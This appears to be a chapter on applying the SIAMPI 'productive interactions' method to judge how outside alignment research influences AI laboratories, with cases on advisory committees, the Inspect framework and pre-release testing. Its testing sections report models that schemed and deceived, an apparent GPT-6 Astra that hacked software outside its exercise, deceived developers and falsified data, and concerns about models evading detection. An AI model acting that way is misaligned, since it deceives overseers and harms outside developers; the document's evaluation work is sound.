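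The people an evaluator interviews may have an interest in the result. Researchers benefit if the evaluator credits them with an impact, and stakeholders may want to please a group they hope to work with again. Evaluators also often hear more from researchers than from stakeholders. In the British ICT programme, the SIAMPI team interviewed 18 researchers and three stakeholders. Kalliomäki, Ruoppila and Airaksinen note that most studies of societal impact take the researchers' perspective, and their own study examines the practitioners' perspective instead.

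The choice of stakeholders can introduce the same bias. The Erasmus team consulted the project's academic lead about whom to interview. This is practical because the lead knows who was involved, but a lead is less likely to think of someone who tried to use the research and gave up. Evaluators should try to find at least some interviewees independently and ask each of them to name others.

**Unaware stakeholders.** Interviewing users doesn't help if they don't know that research influenced them. This is common in ICT, where end users rarely notice the research behind the tools they rely on. Interviewers may then have to raise the influence themselves, as they did in one SIAMPI case. If they first ask what changed and where the idea came from, and only then mention the research, the stakeholder has less opportunity to agree out of politeness. A dated e-mail or an early draft would be stronger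 evidence. For NIVEL, the team also searched the web for mentions of its reports, which can turn up users whom neither the researchers nor the stakeholders would have named.

### What the Erasmus team learned

The Erasmus team, Evaluating Societal Impact, had used the method in two case studies by August 2025, when it posted *Productive Interactions (SIAMPI)*, an introduction to the method. The team's main complaint was that SIAMPI offers no how-to guide, so evaluators must settle many practical questions for themselves, such as when to stop. SIAMPI sets no period for an assessment and includes no guidance on whether to repeat it later. Burghardt recommends agreeing at the start when the evaluators' involvement will end, so that the people in the project can prepare to take over. But the lack of detail also made it easy for the team to adapt the broad list of interview topics to each type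 of stakeholder.

The most useful thing the team made was a map of everyone involved in the project, although this map was not part of the method. It showed how much say each of them had, using a scale from public administration called the participation ladder. The partners discussed the map at one of their meetings, and it prompted them to reconsider how they worked together. Burghardt thinks SIAMPI is best suited to projects like this one, where researchers and users develop something together.

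The team also noticed that SIAMPI has no place for interactions that somebody blocked, or that could have happened but didn't. In one of the ICT cases, a company told a Dutch research team that it could not involve researchers of certain nationalities because of security concerns. Barker and colleagues cite this as the kind of condition that makes researchers walk away. A list of productive interactions would omit such a dispute, although it might be the main reason a piece of research had no users. For the same reason, an evaluator of alignment research should record when an AI laboratory refuses a group access to its models.

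## Direct contact, from informal conversation to advisory roles

A researcher's access to a laboratory, hospital or ministry often depends on who they know there. This kind of direct contact is often the hardest interaction to document.

Personal contact can convey knowledge that papers do not. Researchers write papers for a general reader, so they leave out most of what one particular user would need. In a conversation, the user can describe their problem, and the researcher can explain which parts of the method would help and which tend to fail.

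Some users would never look for a paper, because they don't know that research could help them. *Características de las interacciones con la sociedad de los investigadores de humanidades* (Castro-Martínez and Olmos-Peñuela, 2014) gives the example of a film set in the seventeenth century. The producers may use music or costumes from a later period, and since most viewers won't notice, nothing prompts the producers to check. A historian who knows them could point out the mistake.

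### The medical-imaging project

The best-documented example from SIAMPI began with a Dutch computer science group that had written general software to spread heavy computation over many machines. A senior researcher in medical informatics at a university medical centre wanted to improve the centre's computing. After a few meetings with the group, he began to adapt its software. He needed a test case, so he approached a radiologist who was searching brain images for biomarkers (measurable signs) of Alzheimer's disease. Pharmaceutical companies used these biomarkers in clinical trials.

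The radiologist had thousands of images, and his existing software took half a year to analyse them, but he was reluctant to try the new tool because he couldn't see its value. He happened to play field hockey with an employee of the organisation that provided computing support to the informatics researcher. They talked, and the employee persuaded him to try the tool.

The radiologist and the informatics researcher then had many conversations about what the radiologist needed and what the software could do. The computer scientists had to keep up with their own field, so they preferred to help by e-mail, and the collaborators exchanged over 700 messages. The informatics researcher acted as a translator between the two sides. The finished tool analysed images 300 times faster, which cut half a year's work to one night. De Jong reports that it became widely used at the medical centre.

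By the effort test, the interaction became productive when the radiologist tried the tool, which he did because someone he knew recommended it. But the hockey conversation alone would not have produced a usable tool. The researchers also needed the later conversations and e-mails to adapt general software to one doctor's images.

The importance of the hockey link is uncertain. A doctor who waits half a year for each analysis has a strong reason to try something faster, so the radiologist might have tried the tool anyway. The published quotation about the link also comes from someone other than the radiologist or the support employee. The evidence for the faster analysis is better, because the tool is in daily use. De Jong also expects the tool to speed up the search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but this is only a forecast.

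An evaluator who relied on publications could easily have missed the collaboration. The computer scientists and medical researchers never wrote a joint paper, because work at the frontier of medical imaging counts as merely applied research in computer science, and the computer scientists expected the main journals in their field to be unreceptive.

In de Jong's breast cancer case, the computer scientists had close contact with the wrong people, and their work was little used. They worked intensively with the institute for health care quality but not with doctors, and the institute had few links to the main players in the health system. The lead researcher did not promote the method afterwards, and said that nobody paid or rewarded him for doing so.

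De Jong concludes that contact after the research ends seems to matter for impact, and that a researcher's own social network may motivate this contact more than official incentives do. The four cases fit this conclusion, but they are few, and the team chose them for variety. The protocol was also harder to put into practice than the imaging tool, because it required a whole profession to change, while the tool could start with one radiologist.

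### Long ties without contracts

SIAMPI's Spanish case covered 15 research groups in the humanities and social sciences at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), the country's largest public research organisation. Their ties that had lasted 20 years or more were often between one researcher and one person outside CSIC. These ties frequently had no contract, mainly because no money changed hands. CSIC received about 60% of its budget as core government funding, and its groups often worked without a formal project.

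At the British centre BRASS, by contrast, many contacts began during the life of the centre, typically through introductions by other professionals. Barker and colleagues say that they could identify this difference with their approach but could not explain it. In both countries, stakeholders often first learned of researchers by reading their work and then got in touch.

The team picked the 15 groups because earlier research had shown that they were active outside academia, so the groups show what long ties look like but not how common they are. Surveys are more useful for estimating how common such ties are. Olmos-Peñuela, Molas-Gallart and Castro-Martínez (2014), in *Informal collaborations between social sciences and humanities researchers and non-academic partners*, drew on two studies at CSIC. They found that informal collaborations, which the organisation does not officially record,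 are much more common than formal agreements, and that many stay informal over time.

Two companion papers give figures from a 2011 survey of CSIC researchers. Castro-Martínez and Olmos-Peñuela report that 1,583 people, 37% of those eligible, answered questions on 14 kinds of exchange with companies, public bodies and non-profits. For each of five of these kinds, the table shows the percentage of respondents who had taken part at least once in the previous three years.

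| Kind of exchange | Humanities and social sciences (117 people) | Science and engineering (1,466 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional contact or consultation, with no contract or agreement | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| Advice through committees or expert meetings | 53.0% | 34.2% |
| Research paid for entirely by the outside organisation | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| Licence for a patent or other intellectual property | 3.4% | 22.3% |
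| Creation of a new company with a partner | 1.7% | 3.6% |

Occasional contact without a contract was the most common of the 14 kinds in both groups. This suggests that informal contact is not limited to the humanities, which matters for alignment research because it is closer to engineering than to history. However, the survey counts one phone call in three years the same as a weekly conversation. It shows that informal contact is widespread, but not how often anyone used what they heard.

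Olmos-Peñuela and Castro-Martínez (2014), in *¿Cómo interaccionan los investigadores de Humanidades y Ciencias Sociales del CSIC*, looked more closely at the 117 researchers in the humanities and social sciences and found that 92% had taken part in at least one of five activities outside institutional channels: occasional contact, talks at professional events, committee advice, courses and postgraduate training.

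The 92% figure is less reliable than the 82% figure for occasional contact. For the 92% figure, respondents reported which activities they had taken part in, and the investigators classed all five as outside institutional channels because Spanish researchers can do them without involving CSIC. Some of the courses may still have gone through CSIC. The 82% figure is more reliable because that question covered only contact without a contract or agreement.

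Interviews with CSIC groups in 2007 help explain why so much contact stays informal. Castro-Martínez and Olmos-Peñuela found that a formal agreement could take researchers far more time than giving the help, and that many small companies and associations could not pay. Researchers got other things in return, such as access to materials, new research questions and openings for their students. Neither side needed confidentiality, because historical or social knowledge doesn't lose its value when others have it too.

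Through some of these contacts, specialists in the geography of language helped the Spanish police set up a forensic acoustics laboratory, and gender researchers contributed to the drafting of an equality law. But an earlier working paper, *Knowledge transfer in the Social Sciences and the Humanities* (Castro-Martínez, Molas-Gallart and Olmos-Peñuela, 2010), describes many of the informal links as occasional and of limited reach.

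Researchers disagree about whether informal contact tends to turn into formal collaboration. At the Free University of Amsterdam, the SIAMPI team saw a pattern of informal contact developing into agreements between organisations, but thought the informal contact was often just as valuable. Olmos-Peñuela and Castro-Martínez cite German research in which the two went together, and British research in which academics rarely did both. An evaluator therefore shouldn't take the lack of a contract as a sign that a relationship failed.

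### Informal contact with AI laboratories

Alignment researchers outside the laboratories have particular reason to want personal contact with people inside them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe. An outside group that relies on published papers may therefore spend months on an idea that a laboratory has already tried and dropped.

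*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used 17 semi-structured interviews to find out what people in AI safety believed, because many ideas existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". The interviews revealed more disagreement with standard views than the interviewer had expected. They covered broad beliefs about risk, so they don't show that lunchtime conversations change how laboratories train models.

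Such conversations could affect a laboratory in several ways. An employee who hears about an unpublished result at a workshop can test it months before the paper appears. If the outside group shares a draft, laboratory staff can point out that an experiment doesn't resemble the way they train models, and the group can fix the experiment. A visitor might learn that a published method works but is too slow to run on every conversation, a fact that may never appear in a paper.

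The conditions that keep contact informal in Spain only partly apply to AI alignment research. A conversation at a conference costs nothing and needs no paperwork. But details of training methods and unreleased models have commercial value, so a laboratory has good reason to demand a confidentiality agreement before it shares them. An evaluator can then use the signed agreement as proof of contact, but the agreement prevents anyone from describing that contact.

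**Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.** Laboratories sometimes publish the advice they receive from outsiders. In 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often, in situations where deception was useful to it, that Apollo advised against deploying it internally or externally. Anthropic described the result in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks published at their release.

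Anthropic released a later version and wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in early versions. It also wrote that it had since reduced the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it. Anthropic did not ask Apollo to test the final model.

Anthropic published Apollo's advice in Apollo's own words, including the unwelcome part, which is unusually good evidence of contact. Anthropic also made an effort to use Apollo's work by supplying a model for testing and considering the findings. The evidence that Apollo changed the outcome is much weaker, because Anthropic's staff had already noticed similar behaviour and might have fixed it without Apollo. The advice may still have made them more confident that the problem was real, which would resemble the confirmative impacts that SIAMPI found in health research.

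### Two advisory roles

Advisory roles are easier to document than conversations because they usually have a mandate and a list of members, and sometimes a published result. But an evaluator still has to work out which of the later decisions the advice helped bring about.

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and recommend improvements. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to attack AI models and make them more robust, joined the board and the committee in August.

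In September OpenAI published the committee's recommendations, which included independent oversight of safety, stronger security and more openness about the company's safety work. OpenAI turned the committee, which had been advisory, into an oversight body of the board, with Kolter as chair and without Altman. It also gave the committee the authority to delay a model's release until its members' safety concerns had been met.

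The mandate, the advice and the change in governance are clearly documented, but it is much harder to find out how the committee has used its power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), included proposals for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments.

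UN member states committed to both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, adopted on 22 September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution establishing the panel and the dialogue. On paper, these decisions match the advice very closely.

The dates make the influence harder to judge. The advisory body published its final report only three days before states adopted the compact, and diplomats had been negotiating the text for months. If the body influenced the text, it must have done so earlier, perhaps through its members' contact with negotiators or through its interim report of December 2023, which called for regular expert assessments of AI. The influence could also have run the other way, with the body recommending what diplomats were already likely to accept. An evaluator would need to compare successive drafts of the compact with the body's documents and ask the negotiators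 where the wording came from.

### Why a seat is not enough

Neither case shows that anyone used a particular piece of alignment research. In 2023 Kolter and colleagues published a way to automatically generate strings of text that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. If OpenAI tested its models with this method, it made an effort to use the research. But Kolter's seat on the committee isn't evidence that it did, and OpenAI could have used the published method without giving him one. At the UN, the members advised as a group, so an evaluator can't tell from the recommendations whose research, if anyone's, influenced them.

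An advisory seat is therefore an opportunity for a productive interaction. To show that one took place, the evaluator needs to know what the adviser said, whether it drew on their research, and whether the organisation then tried to use it. An adviser may attend every meeting and mostly give sensible general advice, which is valuable but isn't an effect of their research.

A board seat can be a misleading indicator of a researcher's involvement, as one of SIAMPI's own cases shows. Over more than ten years, a Dutch professor helped a company turn his research into forensic software. Between 2001 and 2005 he met the company every three months, told it about upcoming technical standards and introduced it to his contacts. From 2006 to 2008 they met only twice a year, because the company needed less new academic knowledge. They maintained the relationship through his seat on the company's scientific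 board only from 2009, when the company was concentrating on marketing. An evaluator who counted board seats would have recorded the professor's involvement after his most useful work was over.

Organisations also choose advisers for their reputation. In the CSIC survey, 60% of permanent researchers in the humanities and social sciences had given advice through committees, compared with 33% of postdoctoral researchers. The two groups differed much less in occasional contact, at 84% and 77%. Olmos-Peñuela and Castro-Martínez suggest that outside organisations may look for established names, or that researchers without a permanent job may feel they don't have the time. Either way, an evaluator who relies on committee seats will underestimate the influence of junior researchers.

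An organisation may also want an adviser mainly to make its position look well founded. Researchers who study how organisations use knowledge call this symbolic use, and distinguish it from instrumental use, where research helps to solve a specific problem. An AI laboratory that appoints a respected critic may want the critic's advice, the respectability the appointment brings, or both. The appointment looks the same in each case, so the evaluator has to examine what the laboratory did with the advice.

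Olmos-Peñuela and Castro-Martínez suggest that institutions record committee work, professional events and courses, which are easy to record, but not occasional contacts, which are too vague to make good indicators. This is reasonable for an institution with thousands of staff, but a small alignment group that followed the advice would have a list of its committee seats and no record of its conversations. A better compromise would be to write a short dated note whenever someone at a laboratory says they will try something, since that is when contact starts to become productive.

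### Checking a claim of influence

Suppose a university researcher says she changed how a laboratory tests its models. Over lunch at a workshop, she told an employee that the scenarios in the laboratory's deception test were so artificial that models could recognise it as a test. Four months later, the laboratory rewrote the test. Her account may be true, but it could be unreliable for several reasons.

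When a laboratory changes a test after an informal conversation between a researcher and an employee, the two may remember the conversation differently. People often remember an idea but forget who gave it to them, so the employee may sincerely believe that the laboratory thought of the change alone. The researcher may remember a passing remark as a detailed warning because she now knows that the test changed.

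Both sides also have reasons to give a slanted account of the contact. The researcher may want to show her funders that laboratories listen to her, or play down the contact to protect her reputation for independence. The laboratory may like to appear open to outside advice, but crediting her would mean admitting that its earlier test was flawed. The employee may not want colleagues to know that they discussed the test with her. Researchers who think that work with outside organisations harms their chances of promotion also have little reason to report their contacts. At CSIC, half of the researchers in the humanities and social sciences thought this, compared with 31% in science and engineering.

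The evaluator should interview the researcher and the employee separately, without telling either what the other said. Speaking to whoever decided to rewrite the test also helps, because the employee at lunch may only have passed the point on. The evaluator should then ask for written evidence from the time, such as an e-mail after the workshop, comments on a draft, or the internal proposal to change the test, and can grade the claim by how well the interviews and documents support it.

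| Grade | Support | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | One side remembers the conversation | The researcher says that she raised the problem |
| Corroborated | Both sides describe it in the same way when interviewed separately | She probably raised the problem |
| Dated | A message or draft from before the decision contains her point | The laboratory had her point before it acted |
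| Documented | A decision document gives her point as a reason and credits her | Her point contributed to the change |

Each grade applies to a single claim, so one case can have several grades. The claim that Apollo advised against deploying the early model is documented, because Anthropic published the advice. The claim that the advice caused Anthropic to change the model has much less support.

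Even when a researcher's contribution is documented, the change might have happened without it. The evaluator should ask what the laboratory was planning before the lunch and look for an earlier proposal to rewrite the test. Other pressures may also explain the change. *15 levers to influence frontier ai companies* lists regulation, lawsuits, industry standards, investors and suppliers alongside direct persuasion. If a regulator had asked about the same test a month earlier, the researcher's remark may have mattered less than she thinks.

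A laboratory that won't release a confidential document may still answer a narrow question about it. The evaluator could ask someone there who had no part in the contact to search internal messages and confirm whether the researcher's point appeared before the decision. The laboratory could also supply a redacted proposal showing only the date and the reason for the change. Both methods rely on the laboratory's honesty, so the evaluator should state who did the search. If the laboratory refuses, the evaluator should record "could not be checked", because a refusal is not evidence either that the researcher had no influence or that the laboratory is hiding it.

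Acknowledgements in journal articles are a public record of informal contact that can be studied without anyone's permission. Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, used them to map informal ties between scholars. They found that scholars without such ties had less publication impact, and that informal ties provided support that co-authorship did not capture. The link with impact is a correlation, and successful scholars may attract more contacts. The study is also limited to influence within academia.

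The method could still help with alignment research. If a laboratory's paper thanks an outside researcher for comments on a draft, the evaluator has a rough date and someone to interview on each side. The acknowledgement shows that there was contact, but people also thank others out of politeness, so the evaluator needs the interviews to find out whether anyone used the comments.

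## Papers, software and other shared objects

Most people who use research never meet the researchers. Instead, the knowledge reaches them through things like reports, software and exhibitions. Barker and colleagues call these "carriers", and contact through a carrier is an indirect interaction. Burghardt counts products, policy instruments and training as carriers, although a training course usually involves direct contact with a teacher. A textbook or a recorded lecture fits the category better.

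Researchers often show people an object in person, so the same object can be part of both direct and indirect contact. In SIAMPI's British ICT case, a team at Newcastle University used a laboratory called the Ambient Kitchen to explore how computing could support older people and people with dementia. The team demonstrated its technology to students, city council members, company visitors and the media. A councillor who watched a demonstration had direct contact with the team. If a company later copied the design from a published description, the contact would be indirect, with the description as the carrier.

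Publishing a shared object, such as code, makes it available, but the interaction starts only when a stakeholder looks at it. Groups tend to report availability because they know what they published but seldom know who used it. Download figures help a little, but a download may come from a student, a competitor or an automated script.

### Reading as a first step

In SIAMPI's social science and humanities cases, reading a publication was often the first step towards personal contact. Readers learned something from the publication and also found out whom to ask for more. Barker and colleagues conclude that publications for wider audiences can lead to productive interactions just by making people aware that the research exists.

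In the health cases, personal contact mostly came first, probably because health research institutes like NIVEL in the Netherlands already had user groups to consult. NIVEL's reports could still reach organisations outside those groups.

The team gives no figures for how often reading came first. It also interviewed people who had got in touch, so it could not tell how many readers did nothing. The finding still affects who gets the credit, because an evaluator who records only meetings will miss the paper that led to them. Asking every stakeholder how they first heard of the group would help. For an alignment researcher who knows nobody at a laboratory, a readable paper may be the only way to start a conversation there.

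### Contextual response analysis

Researchers usually can't name the readers who never write to them, so the SIAMPI team looked for NIVEL's unknown readers with a method called contextual response analysis. An analyst enters a report, paper or press release into one or more search engines and collects the web pages that refer to it. The analyst then sorts the pages by the social domain their owners work in, and looks at which domains responded and how strongly. The sorting resembles the earlier Dutch method, in which Spaapen and colleagues distinguished science, industry, politics, the public sector and the general public.

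The team applied the analysis to publications from several NIVEL projects and sorted the references to them into five domains. Many references came from outside universities. Those in health care came from hospitals, general practices, local health authorities, insurers, professional organisations and advisory firms. Newspapers and websites that pass on information to wider audiences formed another domain. The remaining references included personal blogs and businesses unrelated to health.

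About 30% to 50% of the references were in documents or PDFs. Organisations had produced or listed many of these documents, so Barker and colleagues infer that the responses were not "arbitrary or superficial".

The file format is weak evidence for that conclusion. A PDF might be a hospital's new protocol, but it might also be a newsletter or a reading list. The count can't distinguish a ministry that adopted a report's advice from one that rejected it, or show that anyone read past the title. If twenty news sites copy one press release, they look like twenty responses. The search also misses everything on internal networks, where a hospital might keep the protocol that matters most.

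Barker and colleagues describe this web response as both a proxy for social impact and a form of it. By their own criterion of changed behaviour, only "proxy" is defensible. A reference shows that somebody came across the work, but the evaluator still has to find out what they did with it.

The method works better for finding people to interview. If an insurer refers to a NIVEL report but has never dealt with anyone at NIVEL, an evaluator can call the insurer and ask why. Barker and colleagues recommend the analysis partly for this purpose.

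An analyst might sort references to an alignment paper by whether they come from laboratories, other researchers, government institutes, regulators or the press. Twenty mentions in newsletters and none by a laboratory would suggest that the paper interested people who follow the field, but wouldn't show that laboratories had ignored it. Anyone repeating the exercise today would also have to discard machine-written pages, which were not much of a problem in 2011.

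### From citation to changed decision

Once an evaluator has found a stakeholder who mentions the research, it helps to separate four things that the stakeholder might have done.

| Step | What the stakeholder does | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Mentions the work | The document that mentions it |
| Trial | Tries the work on a problem of its own | Results, a log or an account by whoever ran the trial |
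| Routine use | Makes the work part of its normal practice | A written procedure, or the same use in one document after another |
| Changed decision | Acts differently because of the work or its results | Dated records of the plan before and after |

An interaction becomes productive when a stakeholder tries out the research output, and routine use already counts as a societal impact. But a laboratory could run a safety test before every release and never act on the results, so changed decisions need a separate entry. Stakeholders can also skip steps. One alarming trial result may change a decision immediately, and a laboratory can use a tool every day without citing it.

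### Inspect, a shared testing framework

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up repeatable tests of AI models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. *Inspect*, AISI's guide to the software, names Meridian Labs as co-developer and offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

The best-documented user of Inspect is Apollo Research, which advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo had spent about a year developing its own framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a successful three-month trial of Inspect, Apollo announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would retire that framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating others' work.

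Apollo's announcement is a first-hand account of how it tried Inspect, decided to adopt it and committed to using it routinely. The decision concerned Apollo's tools, not the safety of any model. Without Inspect, Apollo would presumably have kept its own framework and spent more time on it. The clearest benefit is therefore the time saved, as AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves".

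AISI also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, and that more than 240 people have contributed to the code. Contributors are better evidence than downloads, because writing code for a tool takes more effort than downloading it. AISI writes that companies use Inspect but names no AI laboratory among them.

Public code partly fills that gap. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour, and built it on Inspect. This is firmer evidence of use than a citation, since Petri needs Inspect to run, but it doesn't show whether using Inspect changed any of Anthropic's decisions.

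### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

Much of what is known about outside evaluations comes from the system cards that laboratories publish. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests by AISI and Apollo.

AISI designed a new test after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to deceive developers and get malicious code accepted. These attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, AISI was unsure how far the results applied to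 real situations. Separate tests found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

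OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, including Apollo's warning about its own results. But its account of the two sets of tests does not mention any changes OpenAI made in response. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI bases its confidence in releasing Astra on "our alignment evaluations", in which Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), also presents Astra as better aligned and does not name AISI or Apollo.

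The documents therefore show that AISI and Apollo tested the model and that OpenAI reported their results. Falsified data fell sharply between the two models, perhaps because OpenAI had learned from a similar test and trained the behaviour away. General improvements in training or Astra's greater awareness of being tested could also explain the change. An evaluator would have to ask OpenAI what caused the fall.

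According to the same card, which OpenAI published, AISI ran its hacking simulation on an internal version of a tool called Inspect Petri. A web search for Inspect would therefore find the card, and an evaluator who sorted the results by publisher would mistakenly record OpenAI, instead of AISI, as a user of Inspect.

### A changed safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra

Tests of biological misuse provide better evidence of a changed decision. They measure whether a model would help someone do harm, rather than whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. But an outside alignment test could influence a laboratory in the same way, and the dates in the biological case are unusually precise.

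SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on 26 October, when OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the unreleased model. One benchmark contained requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio ran it on a version of the model without OpenAI's biological classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. This version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.

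SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the new version refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

The sequence suggests that SecureBio's finding contributed to the change. It began with one trial, well before the work could have become routine. The practical effect was modest because versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout. The improvement matters when someone gets past the classifiers or when OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer.

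OpenAI's own account is less specific. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the highlights of OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", but did not say in that passage who had observed them. It may also have meant a different problem, since a jailbreak is a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals, and the version SecureBio first tested rarely refused these requests.

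SecureBio's interim report would show that OpenAI had the finding before it supplied the new version. An internal record crediting SecureBio would establish the contribution. Neither would show what OpenAI would have done without SecureBio, because OpenAI was running its own tests and might have noticed the drop before release.

### Use that leaves no public trace

An engineer at a laboratory who tries an outside group's method has little reason to say so publicly. The results go into an internal log, and the code that depends on the method stays private. The laboratory may want to keep the details from competitors if the method works, and nobody is likely to write a paper about it if it fails.

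Citations to a method may also disappear as more people use it. Once a method is standard, as reinforcement learning from human feedback now is, engineers can apply it without citing the original papers. A falling citation count could then mean either that people have abandoned the method or that they take it for granted.

Research can also affect a decision by changing what employees believe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic judged whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Papers by outsiders may have shaped what those employees thought, but the survey result would not show which papers did.

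Outside reviewers sometimes see unpublished material. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, for its review. It published two reviews, the first covering the version of the report dated 11 February, and an appendix explains how they differ. Such reviewers could help an evaluator work out where to look, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. Dated versions also help, because laboratories revise their documents. OpenAI expanded the Astra card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests six days after release, so an evaluator should keep copies of both versions.

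### Mentions that promise too much

A system card can also make an outside group look more influential than it was. Even if the laboratory doesn't pay for the work, it decides which models the group may test, when the group gets access and how to present the findings. A respected group's name in the card may reassure readers even if its results arrived too late to affect the release.

Some reassuring results are also hard to interpret. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that much less bad behaviour in future models might make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A clean result from an outside tester may therefore be weaker evidence for releasing a model than its place in the card suggests.

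The outside group may not have tested the version that the public receives. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI later said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards against hacking, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked. SecureBio, by contrast, received candidates for the launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days before release and could check the new refusals itself. An evaluator should ask which version the outsiders tested, what they told the laboratory, and whether they saw the model again after the laboratory changed it.

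## Money and support in kind

An outside group that tests a laboratory's models may also accept money from the laboratory or use its models for free. Both are financial interactions, which Barker and colleagues thought might point to expected and unexpected impacts. A payment can be stronger or weaker evidence of impact, depending on why the funder made it.

### What a payment can show

A payment is good evidence that a funder values research when the funder has already seen results. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In September 2026 it described two large grants in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The first renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. This was more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years, so it presumably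 thought well of the earlier work. The second was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution has no results of its own to judge, so this larger grant mainly shows how much the funder hopes Resolution will achieve.

A payment may also be a sign of an existing relationship. At Leiden University Medical Center, for example, a public-private partnership sustained the contact between cardiology researchers and their stakeholders. But a funder can pay people it has just met. Coefficient Giving first spoke with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days before it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Evaluators should therefore ask when the contact began.

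They should also check whether the money has arrived. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Support in kind is harder to value than money. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A company's price for its own product is probably higher than the cost of supplying it, so such figures can exaggerate what the company gave up. They can also understate what the recipient gained, for example when a laboratory provides an unreleased model that no other funder can offer.

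### Power in the SIAMPI cases

Funders can also influence what researchers study. Barker and colleagues draw on the Dutch health cases to warn that ministries and private funders can dominate research agendas. The risk was greatest when a funder paid for a large share of an institute's projects. The kinds of impact the research had depended partly on who had power in the network, such as a government department that paid for the research or a patient organisation that did not.

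Payments are hard to interpret as evidence of success. If a ministry chooses a question, pays for the answer and acts on it, an evaluator will find a productive interaction with a clear impact, but may find no record of the patients who wanted researchers to study something else.

In other projects the researchers had too much power. The Dutch health funder ZonMw thought that university researchers were too dominant when drawing up projects with other stakeholders. Barker and colleagues add that this disadvantages stakeholders with little research experience. A patient group might know which problem matters most to its members but be unable to turn it into a study, and so end up endorsing the researchers' plan.

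The Dutch computer scientists were more independent. Stakeholders could persuade them to modify their questions but did not frame the projects, and the researchers would refuse conditions like the company's ban on certain nationalities. The team interviewed only three research professors for this case, all from one large department. A department with other sources of income can afford to refuse such conditions, but a small non-profit with one funder might have to accept them or close.

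### Who pays for alignment research

Philanthropists provide most of the publicly disclosed funding. The table combines figures from Manifund and Coefficient Giving with those for three joint or government programmes. These figures cover AI safety broadly, including policy work and training, so spending on alignment research alone is lower. "Use" here means applying the results to train, test or regulate AI models.

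| Funder or programme | Amount | Could the funder use the results itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million in 2025; $200 million expected in 2026 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025; $64 million expected in 2026 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025; $250 million expected in 2026 | No, but it part-owns a company that could |
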